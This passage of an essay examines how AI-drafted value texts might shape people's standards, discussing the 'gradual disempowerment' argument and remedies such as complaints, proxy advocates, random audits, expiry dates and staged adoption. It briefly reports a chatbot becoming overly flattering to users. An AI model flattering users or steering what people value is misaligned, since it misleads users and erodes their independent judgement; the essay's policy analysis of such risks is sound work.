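Jan Kulveit and five co-authors make a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight, vote and create. As AI systems take over these roles, people lose leverage even if no system turns against them. AI systems could also come to produce much of what people read and watch, and so influence what they want. People who lost influence this way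 might not object much.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replied that he was sceptical of this outcome if developers could make individual AI systems do what their designers intend at little extra cost. People could then ask a loyal assistant whether they were losing out and what to do about it. This is a good reply to much of the paper, but it is weaker for AI-drafted values, because the text people are worried about also defines loyalty. If an assistant takes loyalty to mean respecting people's stated wishes, it will be a poor guide to whether loyalty should mean that.

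People still have other sources of judgement, such as friends, doctors, courts, religions and their own experience, and losing $400 hurts whatever an assistant says about it. When ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025, users recognised the problem within days and could easily describe it. I expect AI to have the most influence over standards for things people can't easily feel or count, such as how much independence to keep or whether an apology is due. Competing assistants also help people judge for themselves, as long as their makers write different values into them. They help less if one company's text spreads into other companies' training data.

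A company could keep the draft from influencing people's standards by recording those standards before anybody reads the draft. OpenAI's participants ranked answers without seeing any proposed wording, so the proposals couldn't have influenced their choices. OpenAI's models had still written the four answers they ranked. Participants could also explain their rankings and write their own criteria.

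### The case for relying on complaints

Despite these weaknesses, the argument for relying heavily on complaints is strong, because no drafter, human or AI, can foresee every case. OpenAI notes that real use produces many rare situations that appear only at scale, and that no training process can cover everything.

Complaints would also find rare failures that random inspection would probably miss. If a clause goes badly wrong once in a million conversations and users have 100 million conversations a month, it fails about 100 times a month. If one victim in 20 complains, the company gets about five complaints in the first month. Victims have to notice the failure, so complaints would work far better for a dangerous dose of medicine than for a missing phone contract.

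The people who complain are also less likely than a small panel or a second AI to share a drafter's blind spots. A panel of twelve may include nobody who has been a tenant recently, and a second AI may have learned from much the same material as the first. Ten million users include people of almost every kind. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason to publish a constitution, because many readers care about details and will point out mistakes.

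The strongest argument for fire alarms is that inspectors also need a standard, and the standard itself can be flawed. An inspector who checked the landlord's letter against "respect the user's stated wishes" would pass it, and the gluten limit and Robodebt raised the same problem. People can complain about the text itself, which is easier when the text is public. OpenAI argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". The company should fix the model if the behaviour is a bug, but if it's a feature that hurts people, somebody has to change the text, and the people hurt are often the first to know about the problem.

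### What each remedy would fix

Each remedy from the earlier sections would deal with some of the failures in the worked clause. The table gives my judgement of how much each would help.

| Remedy | Short answers that cost users money | Skills lost over years | The tenant's $400 | Standards shaped by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy complainant | Partly | Little | Yes, with access to evidence | Only if the proxy judges independently |
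| Random audits | Yes | No | Partly | Only if the auditors judge independently |
| Expiry date | No | Partly | No | No |
| Staged adoption | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Little | Partly |

A proxy could speak for the tenant and for two million people who have each lost $5. Its main problem would be finding out about the harm. The American utility advocates did well partly because the law gave them the evidence that companies filed. An office for people affected by AI systems would need a similar right to see samples of what assistants write, or it would learn only about the letters that suspicious tenants brought in. It could do little for the bookkeeper, because nobody can see that harm in any letter.

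Random audits would find the missing phone contracts without anyone complaining. If 2 percent of answers leave out something that costs the user money, auditors reading 2,000 conversations and looking up what a full answer would have included should find about 40 such answers. They would also see the landlord's letter, though not whether the tenant paid. But no transcript would show that a bookkeeper will lack a skill in five years. All of these answers comply with the clause, so the auditors would also need to ask whether each one served the people it affected.

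An expiry date would bring the clause back to the panel after, say, three years. Revising the text every few months doesn't guarantee such a review, because a clause can pass through 25 revisions without anybody discussing it. But the panel would know little more at the second vote than at the first unless someone had collected evidence in between, as Congress found with the phone-records programme. The panel would also have to decide what replaces the clause. Deleting a sentence doesn't undo the training based on it, so the company would have to retrain the model, and the panel would have to check that the retraining worked.

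The company could get that evidence through staged adoption, applying the clause to a random half of its users and delaying it for the rest. Suppose 20 percent of trainee bookkeepers fail their final exam without the clause and 22 percent fail with it. By the earlier rule for sample sizes, the company would need about 6,600 trainees in each group to detect the difference reliably, which is feasible with ten million users. It would also have to think of measuring exam results, find out who passed, and keep the clause from the second group until the exams, by which time it might have replaced the model. Staged adoption would help the tenant little, because the company has records of the landlord but not of him.

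The company could also show the waiting group answers written under the clause, without saying which text produced them, and ask whether they would want such help. Members of this group wouldn't have spent years with an assistant that follows the clause, so it would have influenced their idea of good help less. If they objected to answers that the other half had stopped noticing, the panel would have a reason to review the clause, even though no user had complained.
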